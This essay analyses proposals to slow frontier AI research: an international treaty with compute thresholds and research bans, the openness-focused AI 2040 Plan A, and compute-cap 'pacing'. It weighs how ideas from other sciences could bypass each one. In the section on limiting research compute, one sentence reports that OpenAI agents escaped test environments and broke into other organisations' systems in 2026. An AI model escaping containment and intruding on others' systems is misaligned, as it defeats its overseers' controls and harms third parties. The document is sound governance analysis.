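Governments that want to slow AI have to decide whose research to restrict, and the right choice depends partly on where the ideas that advance AI come from. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitors those above 10^22. Inspectors would also oversee any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

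Limits on compute would not be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. They also worry about sudden advances such as the transformer, and about different kinds of AI that might need far fewer chips. The agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would encourage AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

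Enforcement relies on few people having the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter. Officials could interview many of them, follow their employment and protect whistleblowers.

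If other sciences supplied important ideas, these lists would miss some of the people who had them. No official in 1971 would have had reason to watch Björck and Bowie, who published the iteration that the Muon optimizer now uses. Scher acknowledges that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to. Early tests of new ideas would also be easy to hide, because under the agreement's assumptions 16 H100s can do 10^21 calculations in less than a day. By Barnett's count, about half of the innovations in two leading models needed no more computation than that.

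An idea from another science can speed up AI only after someone turns it into a training method, so inspectors could focus on that step regardless of where the idea came from. Scher proposes checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. This would keep a neuroscientist's learning rule out of the largest known data centres even if it had been published in a journal. The check would fail if the rule worked so well that a small, hidden cluster was enough for training.

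Scher and colleagues warn that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of machine intelligence. Their proposed agreement would require each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. It would also allow restrictions on connectomics and brain-inspired AI if either seemed likely to produce superintelligence. Marblestone's brain-mapping programme would be an obvious candidate for such restrictions.

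These plans would therefore do little harm outside AI only if other sciences have little to offer AI developers. The more useful neuroscience became to developers, the more of it governments would have to restrict. The exemption for narrow systems could also cause difficulties. For example, Ku and colleagues' work on DNA seems like biology research that the exemption would permit, but it later inspired a language model for phones. Scher leaves open exactly which research governments should restrict.

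Automation would also weaken the plan because counting human experts would no longer help much once AI systems can do the research. A copied model could search biology journals for useful methods as easily as it searches AI papers, and it could not become a whistleblower in the usual sense. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before that point.

### Slower research in the open

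The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy. It recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said the plan's first two principles were buying time and complete openness about research. AI would still improve every year, but not explosively.

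The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, would make almost all algorithms, code and experimental results public at once, but keep the models' weights and much of the training data inside guarded data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there to run experiments on the newest models.

Plan A would remove two barriers that now keep outside ideas from reaching AI. Mathematicians could see every awkward calculation inside a frontier model, and neuroscientists could test new learning rules at a scale that universities cannot afford. If other sciences have much to offer, this openness would bring more of their ideas into AI, and regulators would have to work harder to keep progress slow.

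Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments would directly limit how fast companies improve their algorithms, and companies would have less reason to look for new ones because rivals could copy them immediately. The argument about copying applies less well to professors, who already expect others to copy what they publish. It may also understate the advantage of being first, even by a few months.

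Openness would help secret projects too. Plan A guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its proposal, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres. It accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects, and expects public scrutiny to improve regulation. Mathematical contributions would probably leak more than most, since a formula is much easier to copy than a huge collection of training data.

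Critics of Plan A object that it leaves researchers free to discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence would need only modest hardware. Defenders reply that most algorithmic progress has depended on large amounts of compute, which governments can control. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' work, partly supports the defenders. It reports that improvements that help equally at every scale account for less than 10% of the total gain.

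But an improvement that is most valuable at large scale can still be easy to find at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's advantage at 10^15 calculations, which a single H100 can do in a few seconds. Their results also come from one family of methods, used mostly to train models to predict text, so they don't rule out a different approach, perhaps based on how the brain learns, that needs far less compute from the start.

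### Limiting the compute for research

The third proposal would limit AI research but not the use of AI. After OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, several technology leaders called for "pacing" the frontier. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026, written for Forethought) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below full speed while companies continue to deploy AI, for example by capping the compute they use for research.

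Parrack argues that the United States can accept this because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, whereas its lead in research is only a few months. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship held under a cap, halving research compute would slow research by only about 30%.

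A cap on compute does not limit the supply of ideas. If a mathematician found a method that halved the compute needed for every experiment, it would roughly cancel the effect of cutting compute by half, and regulators would have to lower the cap again to keep the same limit on progress.

Continued deployment could also open a way around the cap. Chips that companies no longer used for AI research could run models for mathematicians, biologists and chip engineers, and some of their discoveries might then help AI developers. So far this route looks slow for both new theorems and chips, so it would matter more under a ten-year cap than a one-year cap.

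The interviews with AI researchers suggest one defense of pacing. If compute for experiments is the main bottleneck, new ideas from other sciences would have to wait to be tested, and the cap would make that wait longer. Parrack's reasoning about China suggests another defense. Published discoveries reach both the United States and China, so they would not give China an advantage by themselves, and the country with more compute could test them sooner. That would protect America's lead, but a government that wanted to keep AI progress slow would still have to stop its own companies from using what they found.
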